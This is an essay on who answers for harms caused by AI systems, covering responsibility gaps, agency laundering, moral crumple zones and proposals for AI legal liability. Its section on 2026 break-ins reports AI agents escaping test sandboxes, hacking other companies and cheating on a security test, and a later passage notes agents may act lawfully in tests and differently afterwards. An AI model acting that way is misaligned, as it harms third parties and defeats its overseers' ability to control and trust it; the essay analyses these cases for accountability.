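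Child soldiers are the nearest human comparison. A child makes enough of his own decisions that his officer does not control him, but he is too young to be fully responsible for them. Sparrow expects AI weapons to be in the same position for the foreseeable future.

Sparrow also holds that an army fights justly only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths it causes, and that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who decided and why. He concludes that armies should not deploy such weapons. That makes the gap hard to use as a defence. If it is wrong to deploy a weapon when nobody could answer for what it does, an officer who deploys it anyway can be blamed for that decision, even if he cannot be blamed for the bombing. The comparison with child soldiers also suggests that he is responsible for more than the decision to deploy, since few people would excuse a warlord for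 a massacre by children he had armed but couldn't control.

### An agent that creates other agents

A more recent version of the argument concerns copyright. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a user makes a lawful request to an AI agent called CreatorBot, asking for a comprehensive report on market trends. To produce it, CreatorBot creates many further agents, called ScraperBots, which copy huge amounts of copyrighted material.

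Mukherjee and Chang argue that American law gives the copyright owners nobody to sue. The owners cannot sue the agents, which are not legal persons. For direct liability, courts look for whoever in effect pressed the copy button, and the ScraperBots did that, not the user. Contributory liability requires that the user knew of the infringement or was wilfully blind to it, and a request for a market report is evidence of neither. Liability for someone else's infringement requires the right and ability to supervise it, which the user lacked in practice. The developer can rely on a 1984 Supreme Court decision that protected Sony's video recorder because it had substantial lawful uses.

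This argument is strongest for a user who makes the request once and knows nothing about the copying. A user who repeats the request a week after an owner complains knows that the system is likely to copy again. A business that sold thousands of such reports would also have trouble explaining why it never asked where the material came from.

Mukherjee and Chang also do not conclude that nobody is to blame. They write that an AI system's independence "veils" human choices, and they propose a framework for gathering evidence about those choices. Much of what they describe is therefore a problem of proof. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the usual concept of a responsibility gap is defective and proposes replacing it with two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Some such distinction seems necessary, because someone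 may be responsible even when nobody knows who.

Mukherjee and Chang use a real case to show how autonomy can obscure what was foreseeable. In October 2023, a self-driving car operated by Cruise hit a pedestrian and then dragged her while pulling over. But investigators found that the car had carried out a pre-programmed safety routine, whose human designers had not adequately allowed for someone being trapped underneath.

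Their example of pricing programs is harder to answer. Several sellers each let a program set their prices. Economists have found in experiments that such programs can learn to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating or being told to collude. Someone would have to look at all the programs together to see the cartel, and each seller sees only its own. A seller who had never heard of this research may have had no reason to expect the harm.

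### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026 AI companies had real cases of agents doing things nobody had asked them to do. OpenAI announced on 21 July that an agent under test had escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, another AI company (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Farrar reports that the agents were trying to cheat on a security test. OpenAI had set the test but had not told them to attack Hugging Face.

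Anthropic disclosed four break-ins between 30 July and 9 September, all during cybersecurity exercises that it had described to the models as simulated. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the company judged the models' behaviour misaligned, meaning at odds with what it intended. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but Anthropic found no attempt to hide what they did. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and the Indian Express in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

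Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, wrote in early August that nobody was quite sure of the answer. That month a coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). On 16 November California sued the company, accusing it of unfair competition and of being a public nuisance. The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money that people and organisations lost, and pay penalties of $2,500 per violation (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

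California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The state alleges that OpenAI tested models it "knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment, deliberately left out safeguards that its public models have, and ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. OpenAI replies that since the incident it has published a technical report and an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It complains that the lawsuit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

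No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true. The state has not had to argue that anyone at OpenAI chose to break into Hugging Face, because its complaint is about how the company built and tested its models and what it told the public. The state also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than eighty times during testing. Some of those events may have come after July, so the number does not establish what the company knew at the time. Still, after so many, OpenAI could not easily excuse another by saying it was unexpected. OpenAI's reply that every major lab has identified the problem also weakens that excuse, because a company can prepare for a known problem.

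Farrar seems wrong to present the July break-in as one version of the ownerless "wolf" scenario, because OpenAI made the agents, ran the test and decided how to contain them. It controlled those decisions even if it later lost control of the agents.

### Tracing responsibility back

The most common reply to Matthias is that somebody decided to use the machine, even if nobody controlled it when it did harm. Similarly, the drunken captain could have stayed sober, even though he could not steer when the storm came. Himmelreich (2019) argues that people who believe in the responsibility gap wrongly assume that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons inflict harm. An officer may be unable to choose which building a weapon hits, but he can prevent the harm by not deploying it.

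Matthias partly anticipated this. In a footnote, he concedes that the manufacturer of the lift might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings, but calls this "a different point". He is right if the danger that should have stopped the sale was fire, because the manufacturer's fault then has nothing to do with the missed meeting. But if someone sets out in a car with bad brakes and hits a cyclist, we hold him responsible for the collision as well as for setting out, because a collision is the kind of harm that bad brakes make likely.

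Much therefore depends on what the operator could foresee when he deployed the system. Matthias does not think statistics are enough, because knowing that 97% of lifts perform almost perfectly does not rule out errors. But people can be careless without knowing exactly what will happen. A brewer who knows that one bottle in a thousand bursts has a duty to do something about it, even if he does not know which one will burst.

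Courts take much the same approach. Blycha, Myint and colleagues explain in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) that the kind of harm must be foreseeable, but not the precise way it happens. They cite *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a British case in which Post Office workers left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell in while two boys were playing there, and an explosion badly burned one of them. The boy won because the workers could have expected a child to burn himself on a lamp, even though nobody could have expected the explosion. Blycha and colleagues infer that an AI agent's unpredictability is itself part of the foreseeable risk, so an operator cannot use it to deny that the harm was foreseeable. They add that, after the published incidents, operators know or ought to know that agents sometimes exceed their instructions.

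So it matters how broadly one describes the harm. "Something may go wrong" is true of every machine, and would make anyone who uses one responsible for whatever harm it causes. Nobody could have foreseen that the debt collector's agent would tell this particular woman that the police were coming on Friday. But a debt collector could foresee that an agent with a target for recovering money might threaten people, since human collectors did it often enough for Congress to pass a law against it. Even in the unforeseen version, the firm could foresee this kind of harm, so if anything excuses the firm, it is the care it took in testing.

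Defenders of the gap can accept all this and point out that a careful operator's system may still cause harm for which nobody is to blame. In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) argue that such harm is either blameless or the fault of others, such as designers, manufacturers or regulators, and that neither case is a responsibility gap. Similarly, we don't speak of a responsibility gap when a well-maintained car's steering fails.

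Sparrow designed his example to resist this reply. The aircraft killed the soldiers on purpose, so it seems inadequate to call their deaths an accident. I think the two sides disagree mainly on this point.

 

*Responsibility gaps and technology*, by Oimann and Tollon, connects the dispute to an older one about resentment and similar attitudes, and attributes the problem to how we think about responsibility, not to advanced technology. The soldiers' families would surely resent what happened, but this does not show that somebody deserves their resentment, since people can also resent a storm.

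### Whether the gap exists or matters

Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* rejects both the pessimists, who would halt AI systems because of the gap, and the optimists, who hope to bridge it. The paper distinguishes attributing an act to someone, holding them to account for it, and asking them for reasons. This distinction is a problem for Matthias, who treats being able to explain oneself as one form of responsibility, because a careful debt collector can explain why it used an agent, how it tested the agent and what it has changed since. A defender of Matthias could reply that the woman wants to know why she was threatened, and that the firm cannot tell her. That is a real loss, but the firm still has much of its own conduct to explain.

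Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, allows that gaps may exist, but challenges pessimists to say when they occur and why anyone should worry about them. Victims can still receive compensation, for instance, where the law imposes liability without fault. Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, replies that a responsibility gap that troubles nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers no one. Champagne is probably right about what the word "gap" implies, but Königs could drop the word and say that some harms are nobody's fault, and whether to worry about them would still be an open question.

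Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest filling the gap by agreement: a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. This partly answers Sparrow's worry about unfairness, because that person would have volunteered. The proposal works well for compensation and explanation but less well for blame, since offering to pay for a neighbour's broken window does not make someone the person who broke it.

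### Gaps that an operator wants

Nobody in Matthias's examples wanted a responsibility gap. The owner of the lift, for instance, would have preferred it to arrive on time. But other operators might welcome a gap. In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) considers the most pressing ethical risk of military AI to be that commanders will use it as a pretext for surrendering their own responsibility for judgement. A debt collector could similarly reason that threats bring in money but employees who make them get the firm sued, whereas an agent nobody fully understands would let it collect the money and claim that the threats were a surprise.

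This plan fails morally because Matthias's argument applies to people who lacked foresight and control, and this operator has enough of both to be responsible. An operator who deploys a system to avoid answering for a harm already has that harm in mind, and he could choose not to deploy the system. He may not know which debtor the agent will threaten, but he knows that it will probably threaten some.

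He might object that he had no particular harm in mind and chose an obscure system only to have something to blame. He would then have foreseen less, but he could have found out more and chose not to, like the firm that left its transcripts unread. Premise 1 does little to excuse people who deliberately keep themselves ignorant. He might also quote Sparrow, who writes that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for its actions. That principle is too strong even for human beings, because the East German guards decided to fire and the leaders who relied on them to do so were also guilty.

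*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, by John Danaher, gives a more sympathetic reason for wanting a gap and argues that such gaps are sometimes welcome. If a hospital has one bed and two patients who will die without it, the staff might let a machine choose so that no doctor has to live with having chosen. The hospital would still have to explain why it used the machine and how the machine ranks patients. It could do this openly, whereas the debt collector's plan depends on nobody learning why it bought the agent.

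The plan may still succeed in court. Suppose one user hopes that CreatorBot will copy everything it can find, but is careful to ask only for a market report. Another user makes the same request, not knowing it will lead to copying. Both requests lead to the same infringements. The first user is responsible for the copying, but a copyright owner may be unable to prove what he hoped for unless he told someone.

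## The view that operators stay responsible but avoid answering

Such an operator may be protected by a lack of proof, but it can also make itself hard to question in the first place. Rubel and colleagues call this agency laundering, after money laundering. A criminal can add illicit cash to the takings of an honest restaurant so that it appears to have come from diners. Similarly, an operator can mix its own decision with the workings of a program so that people who dislike the result investigate the program instead of the operator.

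### The two department chairs

On this account, an operator launders its agency when all five of these conditions hold:

1. It is morally responsible for some area of activity.
2. It makes sure that something else (a process, a person or an organisation) helps to cause what happens in that area.
3. It suggests, openly or by implication, that what this other thing does is neutral, reliable or good in some other way that matters morally.
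4. By doing so, it hides how far it caused the outcome itself.
5. As a result, it fails to account adequately for events for which it is morally responsible.

The department chair who wanted to be rid of phlogiston studies meets all five. Her authority over the curriculum makes her responsible for it, and her committee becomes part of the explanation for what happens. She also implies that its members will weigh the evidence and might surprise her, although she chose them because they would not. Her colleagues therefore see that a committee abolished the subject, but not that she arranged it. When the phlogiston specialists complain, she tells them about the committee, but she owes them her reasons for wanting their subject gone. Withholding those reasons wrongs them even if the subject deserved to go.

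Suppose another chair also wants to abolish phlogiston studies, and knows that the subject has so few supporters that any committee would vote to abolish it. She appoints a committee because she believes that departments should govern themselves democratically. The first three conditions hold for her too, and the fourth probably does. Rubel and colleagues say that she is innocent because the fifth does not hold. Her committee is genuine, so she has to account only for setting it up, and she can do that truthfully.

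This verdict is a little generous. The democratic chair put phlogiston on the agenda knowing how the vote would go, and Rubel and colleagues admit that the committee may obscure her part in that. If a specialist asks why she raised the matter, "the committee decided" is as poor an answer from her as from the other chair. She seems innocent only if she is also willing to answer that question.

Suppose the firm in the debt-collector case expected threats and tells the woman who complains that a carefully vetted automated system makes its calls. All five conditions hold. Suppose instead that the firm tested the agent carefully and did not expect the threat. It does not launder its agency if it tells her what it tested, what it missed and what it has changed. But if it says only that AI is unpredictable, it may be laundering its agency even though it did nothing wrong before the call, because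 the definition does not require an operator to have failed in any other duty.

### Four real cases

In 2017 journalists at the American investigative newsroom ProPublica used Facebook's automated system to buy advertisements aimed at a category of users called "Jew hater". The category's audience of just over 2,200 people was too small for the system, which suggested adding other categories, including "Second Amendment". Facebook approved the advertisements with minor changes. Its chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, later said the company had "never intended or anticipated" such a use.

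Rubel and colleagues believe her, but they still count this as laundering. Facebook had saved money by letting programs create the categories and sell the advertisements with hardly any human checks. In doing so, it implied that the categories were fit to use. Its explanation then drew attention to how the programs worked, when Facebook owed the public its reasons for leaving them unsupervised. A critic might reply that Facebook was merely careless, but Rubel and colleagues answer that a company can launder whatever responsibility it has, large or small.

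Rubel and colleagues reach different verdicts on two very similar practices at the ride-hailing company Uber. Its app reminds drivers that they are close to an earnings goal, and offers them the next passenger before they have dropped off the last. Some drivers find this manipulative, but Uber openly says that it does these things to keep people driving, so it is not laundering. Uber also alerts drivers when it predicts that passengers will outnumber drivers and fares will rise, as on New Year's Eve. Drivers respond by going to work, which may end the shortage and the higher fares. Travis Kalanick, then the head of Uber, said of these fares, "The market is setting the price." But Uber designed the pricing system and sent the message that brought the drivers out, so Rubel and colleagues count this as laundering.

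The third case is from Houston. From 2012, its school district used a program called EVAAS to score teachers by their pupils' results in annual tests. In the first three years, the district got rid of between 20% and 25% of the teachers rated ineffective. The program belonged to a private company, SAS, and teachers could not check their scores. The district would not correct mistakes either, because it would have had to pay to run the whole analysis again, which might change every other teacher's score.

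The district defended EVAAS as a reliable measure of pupils' progress, but pupils' progress is not the same as a particular teacher's contribution to it. The American Statistical Association warned in 2014 that most studies find teachers have only a small effect on such scores. The district was therefore giving dismissed teachers a poor explanation and using the program's reputation to support it. This is probably the clearest of the four cases, because the teachers had an obvious right to reasons and the district's own system prevented anyone from finding the real ones.

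Rubel and colleagues use the last case to show how an operator can avoid laundering. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to crimes connected with a drive-by shooting. A program called COMPAS rated him a high risk for reoffending, and the judge mentioned the rating when giving him a sentence in the maximum range. The state's supreme court barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required warnings about the program's limits. But it upheld the sentence because the judge had given independent reasons, including Loomis's conduct during earlier supervision. If the judge had simply written that he agreed with COMPAS, he would have been laundering his agency.

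Rubel and colleagues notice, but leave open, the possibility that the judge was persuaded by the score and found the other reasons afterwards. They say that he would then have obscured the program's influence and not his own. That is true, but Loomis would still not have learned why he got that sentence. The department chair did wrong because the reasons she gave were not her real ones. A rule that judges must state independent reasons ensures that a human being answers, but the judge could still give reasons that did not lead to the sentence.

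### How laundering differs from similar ideas

In a responsibility gap, nobody is responsible for a harm, whereas laundering requires somebody who is. Rubel and colleagues add that claiming a gap can be a way of laundering. In a variation on Matthias's example of a robot dog that injures a child, they suppose that the manufacturer sold the dog as a safe toy without fully testing whether it could knock a toddler over. If the manufacturer then says that the dog's learning was too opaque for anyone to foresee the injury, it draws attention away from its decision to sell the dog without fully testing it.

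In a later book chapter, Rubel and colleagues describe merely blaming a machine as a straightforward denial of responsibility rather than laundering. Laundering is more insidious because the operator has first given the machine a real part in the outcome and vouched for it, so the operator's excuse is partly true.

The programmer Maciej Cegłowski said in 2016 that machine learning is "like money laundering for bias". For example, if police have watched Black neighbourhoods more closely than others, a program trained on their records may send them back to the same streets, and its calculations will look neutral. Rubel and colleagues regard this as one kind of agency laundering, but they also use the term for cases without bias, such as Uber's, in which drivers were misled about fares. The legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst use "masking" for something narrower, in which a person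 who means to discriminate hides that intention behind a data-mining system. An employer who picks a hiring program because it will reject older applicants is masking. If Sandberg was telling the truth, Facebook was not masking, because it did not intend to discriminate.

### Laundering by accident

Sandberg may have been sincere, which raises the question of whether an operator can launder its agency without meaning to. Rubel and colleagues think their definition allows for unintentional laundering, but are unsure how much it matters morally. Johnston (2023), in *The Algorithm Decides*, argues that it happens fairly innocently, when people explain an opaque system in human terms. They want to help the person affected by a decision, but describing the program as though it had made up its mind makes it harder for that person to find someone to appeal to.

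A clerk at the collection firm might kindly tell the woman that "the system looked at your history and decided you don't qualify for smaller payments". A manager chose the cut-off and could change it. The clerk has not lied or tried to protect anyone, but the woman now thinks there is no one to argue with.

The democratic chair seems to have been excused because her account was complete as well as sincere. On that reading, sincerity alone doesn't excuse the clerk's firm for accidental laundering, because the clerk's account left out the manager. Intention still affects how much blame is due. It also affects the remedy, because a firm that launders by accident should be glad to have its letters rewritten.

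### The objection from ordinary delegation

Critics may object that the definition catches nearly everyone who delegates. A hospital manager who hires a surgeon is responsible for patients' care, gives someone else a part in it, and implies that the surgeon is competent. Patients think about the surgeon and hardly ever about the manager. People also commonly rely on processes they cannot see into. Ferreira argues in *Inscrutable processes* that being inscrutable does not automatically make guidance inappropriate, and that the same is true of many social processes that don't involve algorithms.

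Rubel and colleagues can reply that the manager launders her agency only if she also fails to account for something she should. If a patient asks why she hired this surgeon, she can produce his record. The verdicts on Uber's reminders and on Loomis show that the definition excludes some operators, so the objection that it covers everybody is wrong.

But this reply depends almost entirely on the last condition's requirement of an *adequate* account, and people disagree about what is adequate. Facebook might say that it owed the public a repaired system, which it promised, but not an explanation of its staffing. Rubel and colleagues mention that people have asked them whether David Cameron laundered his agency through the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, and they leave it to the reader to decide. Two people who agreed on every fact about the referendum could still answer differently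 if they disagreed about what a prime minister has to explain after a vote.

The definition is therefore more useful for working out what to ask than for settling hard cases. The woman in the debt-collector case should ask why the firm bought the agent, what the trials showed, and who could have turned it off, rather than let the conversation stay on how the agent chooses its words. A firm that fully answers her questions is not laundering its agency, although its answers may well show that it is guilty of something worse.

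### The moral crumple zone

Sometimes people are blamed for harm they had little control over. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, names this after the part of a car that is built to collapse in a crash to protect the driver. In a highly automated system, the nearest person may similarly absorb the blame, but this protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. Control room staff thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, so the staff judged its level from a tank that stayed full throughout. Managers had also ignored a filter problem for weeks and told workers to cut corners when testing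 valves.

Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it. At the steepest angles the computer rejected its readings as invalid, so the stall warning stopped. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. Airbus knew that the airspeed sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this aircraft.

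Elish does not deny that these people made mistakes, but argues that a crumple zone is more than a scapegoat because it can come from the way a system is designed and approved. Regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have failed.

Blame does not always fall this way. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave cancer patients massive overdoses. The screen wrongly showed that no dose had been delivered, so the technician gave another. By the time the public found out, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish infers that crumple zones tend to form soon after a well-publicised accident, before anyone has examined the design.

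In Tempe, the backup driver of Uber's self-driving car faced charges over a pedestrian's death. Within days of the death, the police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault. Federal investigators later reported that Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that the Volvo's own automatic braking, which would probably have stopped the car in time, did not work while Uber's software was driving. The driver's inattention still mattered, but Uber's design decisions had left her as the only safeguard.

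An operator could build a crumple zone deliberately. The debt collector might give one employee a stop button and four hundred simultaneous calls to watch, then sack him when a debtor complains. Rubel and colleagues' definition covers this too, since an operator can launder its agency through a person. To judge who should answer for an AI system, we therefore need to know how much the human in charge of it could see and do, not only that there was one.

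### Responsibility passed by contract

Companies can also pass responsibility along in writing. Elish recounts that in 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed four barriers to accountability for computers, including that companies own software without being liable for it. With AI, the developer's terms can assign responsibility to whoever uses the system. Subscribers to xAI's Grok Bot, for instance, are legally responsible for the calls it makes. A developer's published guidance can also shift responsibility. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, stated clearly that it had not designed the program for sentencing. If a judge uses it for sentencing anyway, both can deflect blame, the judge by citing the score and Northpointe by citing its guidance.

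Suppose the debt collector's contract with its developer forbids threats and requires the firm to review the agent's calls and pay any claims. Those terms may settle which company ends up paying, but they do not show what either company knew. They also do not normally take away any claim that the woman who got the call has against either company, because she did not agree to them.

Such terms may be fair, because the firm can read its own transcripts while the developer may have no right to see them. They seem much less fair if the developer advertises the agent as a replacement for staff, knowing that its customers will have nobody to review the calls. The developer has then given the firm a duty that it expects the firm to neglect, and the developer can cite that duty whenever someone asks about the agent's design. By Rubel and colleagues' test, the developer would be laundering its agency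 through its customer.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit a girls' primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that 156 civilians died, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported the deaths of 168 children and 14 adults. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the war's first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's AI-enabled platform that combines intelligence and helps to pick targets.

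The Pentagon has investigated the strike but had not published its findings by 26 November. American officials have told journalists that outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI caused the strike. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired general, accepts that AI helped with the targeting but believes a human made the final decision.

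Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was to blame (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played (*Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, The Next Web, June 2026). The New York Times reported in March 2026 that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest.

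Iranian officials call the strike a war crime, and a UN mission found grounds to believe that it was one. The United States says that it never intentionally targets civilians, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Senators demand Pentagon release Iran school strike investigation findings*. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. The US statement does not answer that complaint, because a military can fail to take precautions without intending to hit a school.

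The first three of Rubel and colleagues' conditions seem to hold. The US military is responsible for choosing its targets, and it gave Maven a part in the process. It also vouched for its AI tools when Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, said in March that they let leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". It has not yet given an adequate account. The Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the administration had not directly accepted blame, although the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit.

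However, laundering requires that the machine hide the operator's part, and so far the main obstacle to seeing that part has been an unpublished report. Investigators submitted their findings in April. An official quoted by KEYT, a Californian television station, attributed the delay to the need to look further into failures going back years. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that advisers to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, were holding back a nearly finished document until after the elections of 3 November. A government can withhold a report without AI, so the public evidence shows that the Pentagon has refused to answer but does not clearly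 show that it has laundered its agency.

That could change when it does publish. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) blames the software in its headline, but the findings it describes are old intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system, all of which people were responsible for. According to CNN's sources, as reported in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, the military's own targeting platform displayed repeated warnings to recheck the old intelligence, and people ignored them for the sake of "expediency". If so, blaming the software would be particularly misleading, because heeding its warnings might have saved the school.

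Insisting that a human made the final decision could mislead people too. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the people who review targets have an "exceedingly small" amount of time to do it. A thousand targets in a day is more than forty an hour, although many reviewers may have shared the work. If the Pentagon eventually names an officer who approved the school as a target, it will also need to explain how long the officer had to review it, whether the officer saw the warnings, and who set the pace of the strikes.

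## The view that the AI should answer as a separate party, and what company law shows

When the developer, the operator and the human supervisor can each blame someone else, one remedy would be to let the injured person sue the AI system itself. The law doesn't currently allow this. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* by Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) reports that AI systems count as objects, not as holders of rights and duties, wherever the law has ruled on the question. When an object does harm, courts look for a person behind it. Lawsuits against objects do exist, such as *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828), but they let a court decide who is entitled to property when its owner is absent or unknown, not whether the object is to blame.

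In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Later EU proposals dropped the idea, according to *Tool or Colleague?*, an essay against personhood for AI. Idaho and Utah have passed laws denying AI legal personhood. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, which draws on interviews with state representatives, found that legislators there tied personhood to genetics, though Idaho's stated reasons also included keeping individuals accountable.

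Something can be a legal person without resembling a human being. A company is one because the law lets it own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. The most developed proposals for AI legal personhood copy this model, so they do not depend on whether an AI system is conscious or deserves moral concern.

### Companies run by AI

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a new kind of company called an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. Identifiable people would own it and AI agents would run it. The agent in charge would hold a secret digital key and could issue other agents limited passes, such as one to inspect an account or one to spend up to $100. Anything an agent did with a valid pass would count as the A-corp's act. The A-corp could not argue that a junior agent had exceeded its authority, because the law would not recognise the junior agent.

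Their first argument is that A-corps would let investigators identify who was behind an act. They imagine a householder in 2030 who lets an AI assistant speed up the home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model, and sends out cheap open-source agents that later disappear. Three months later the FBI comes to the house because its connection has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The logs point to an agent that nobody claims. If the agents had worked through an A-corp, investigators could have followed the signed passes back to the key and looked up the owner in a public register.

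This is a real benefit, but it does not require the AI to be liable. A number plate links a car to its keeper without making the car liable for accidents. A law could similarly require every AI agent that phones a debtor to give a registered number identifying the firm that deployed it.

The second argument is that a court could seize an A-corp's money, whereas a judgment against an AI agent would be worthless because the agent owns nothing. But the A-corp's money comes from the owner or from the business, and the owner decides how much to leave in the A-corp.

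The third argument, about deterrence, is the most original. Arbel and colleagues ask us to imagine a legal system in which, if a Walmart employee went on a murderous rampage, only Walmart could be held liable. Walmart often could not have foreseen the attack, but the employee could have chosen not to commit it. Likewise, an operator may choose, test and instruct an agent with care and still be unable to watch every decision it makes. Penalising the operator then prevents nothing. But agents need money and computing power to achieve any goal, so an agent that competently pursues a goal will avoid acts that would lose its A-corp more than they gain it. Liability can therefore deter an agent that doesn't fear punishment, as long as it takes the loss into account.

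If that is right, an agent collecting debts through an A-corp would stop making threats once the awards to debtors exceeded the extra money the threats brought in. It might continue if few debtors sued, but so might a human debt collector.

The argument is weaker when the owner wants the harm done. Arbel and colleagues expect badly run A-corps to lose their money and fail, leaving the better ones. But such an owner might accept an A-corp's failure if it could take the profits out first and start another. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that an owner could withdraw all the assets as dividends and wind the A-corp up. They also expect the cost of registering and funding each A-corp to discourage people from creating too many, but whether it would deter this kind of owner depends on how high it is.

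### Duties without personhood

O'Keefe and colleagues would give AI agents legal duties without making them legal persons. They call such an agent a "legal actor". The law would treat certain acts as the agent's own and require it to obey certain rules, but the agent need not have any rights. Young children have rights and few duties, so the reverse is coherent too. They argue that if a knife could perceive that someone was about to commit murder with it and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require the knife to retract it.

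Under this proposal, the collection agent should refuse to threaten the woman even if the firm orders it to. The firm and the developer would have their own duty to make sure the agent was built to refuse. They would also have a duty not to use what O'Keefe and colleagues call an "AI henchman", an agent that breaks the law whenever that serves the person it works for. In the riskiest settings, especially government, an operator might have to prove that its agent follows the law before deploying it.

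Many offences require intention or knowledge, which an AI system may not have. O'Keefe and colleagues offer several solutions. A court could infer something like intention from the agent's instructions and recorded reasoning, as it infers a person's intention from outward signs. Or legislators could write a parallel set of offences for AI agents that leaves out the mental element. An agent would then break the rule against deceiving customers by making false statements to get their money.

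Some critics say that putting duties on the machine takes them off the people behind it. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that giving the machine duties more accurately reflects what those people are doing, which is creating and directing a new kind of actor. This reply works as long as the people have a duty too. A duty on the agent alone would do little for the woman who got the call, because the agent has no money to compensate her. The agent's duty would be more useful as a standard for judging the firm, since a court could ask whether the firm took reasonable steps to deploy an agent that would not make threats.

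Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, points out that people can already sue some bodies that are not legal persons. A claimant in England can sue an ordinary partnership in the firm's name. A Spanish investment fund has its own tax number and assets, and needs a regulator's approval to operate. An AI agent could similarly pay damages from a reserved computing budget, and a regulator could withdraw its licence if it kept trying to break the law.

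However, one feature Hernandez Delgado looks for in a model is that the people connected with the body are not automatically liable for what it does. An agent with a reserved fund could therefore protect its operator just as an A-corp could, without being a legal person. The protection comes from the limit on how much a victim can recover and from whom. Hernandez Delgado also warns that agents may behave lawfully during tests and differently afterwards. In that case, a certificate of good behaviour might mainly help the operator defend itself.

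### Whether this builds a shield

The chief objection to all these proposals is that they would help operators escape responsibility. The Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs be people too?* compares an AI entity to a foreign subsidiary, meaning a company that another company controls. A firm could set up the AI entity, have it take risks the firm would not be comfortable taking, and let it fail when things went wrong. *Beyond Personhood* (2025) notes that some scholars expect limited legal standing for AI to make liability easier to assign, while others expect it to shield people from it.

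Something similar happened with another novel legal body, the International Tin Council, an organisation of states that bought tin to keep its price up. It ran out of money in 1985, owing hundreds of millions of pounds to banks and metal traders. In 1989 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the creditors could not sue the member states for the Council's debts, because they had dealt with the Council and not with its members. Those creditors had at least chosen to deal with the Council, whereas a debtor does not choose who phones her.

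Defenders of AI liability have three main answers. The first is compulsory insurance, which the European Parliament suggested in the same 2017 resolution. Most countries already require drivers to have insurance, and an insurer would pay the victim even if the A-corp had no assets. The second is to require the owner to put a minimum amount of capital into the A-corp and leave it there. The third is to keep the owner liable for its own part in the harm.

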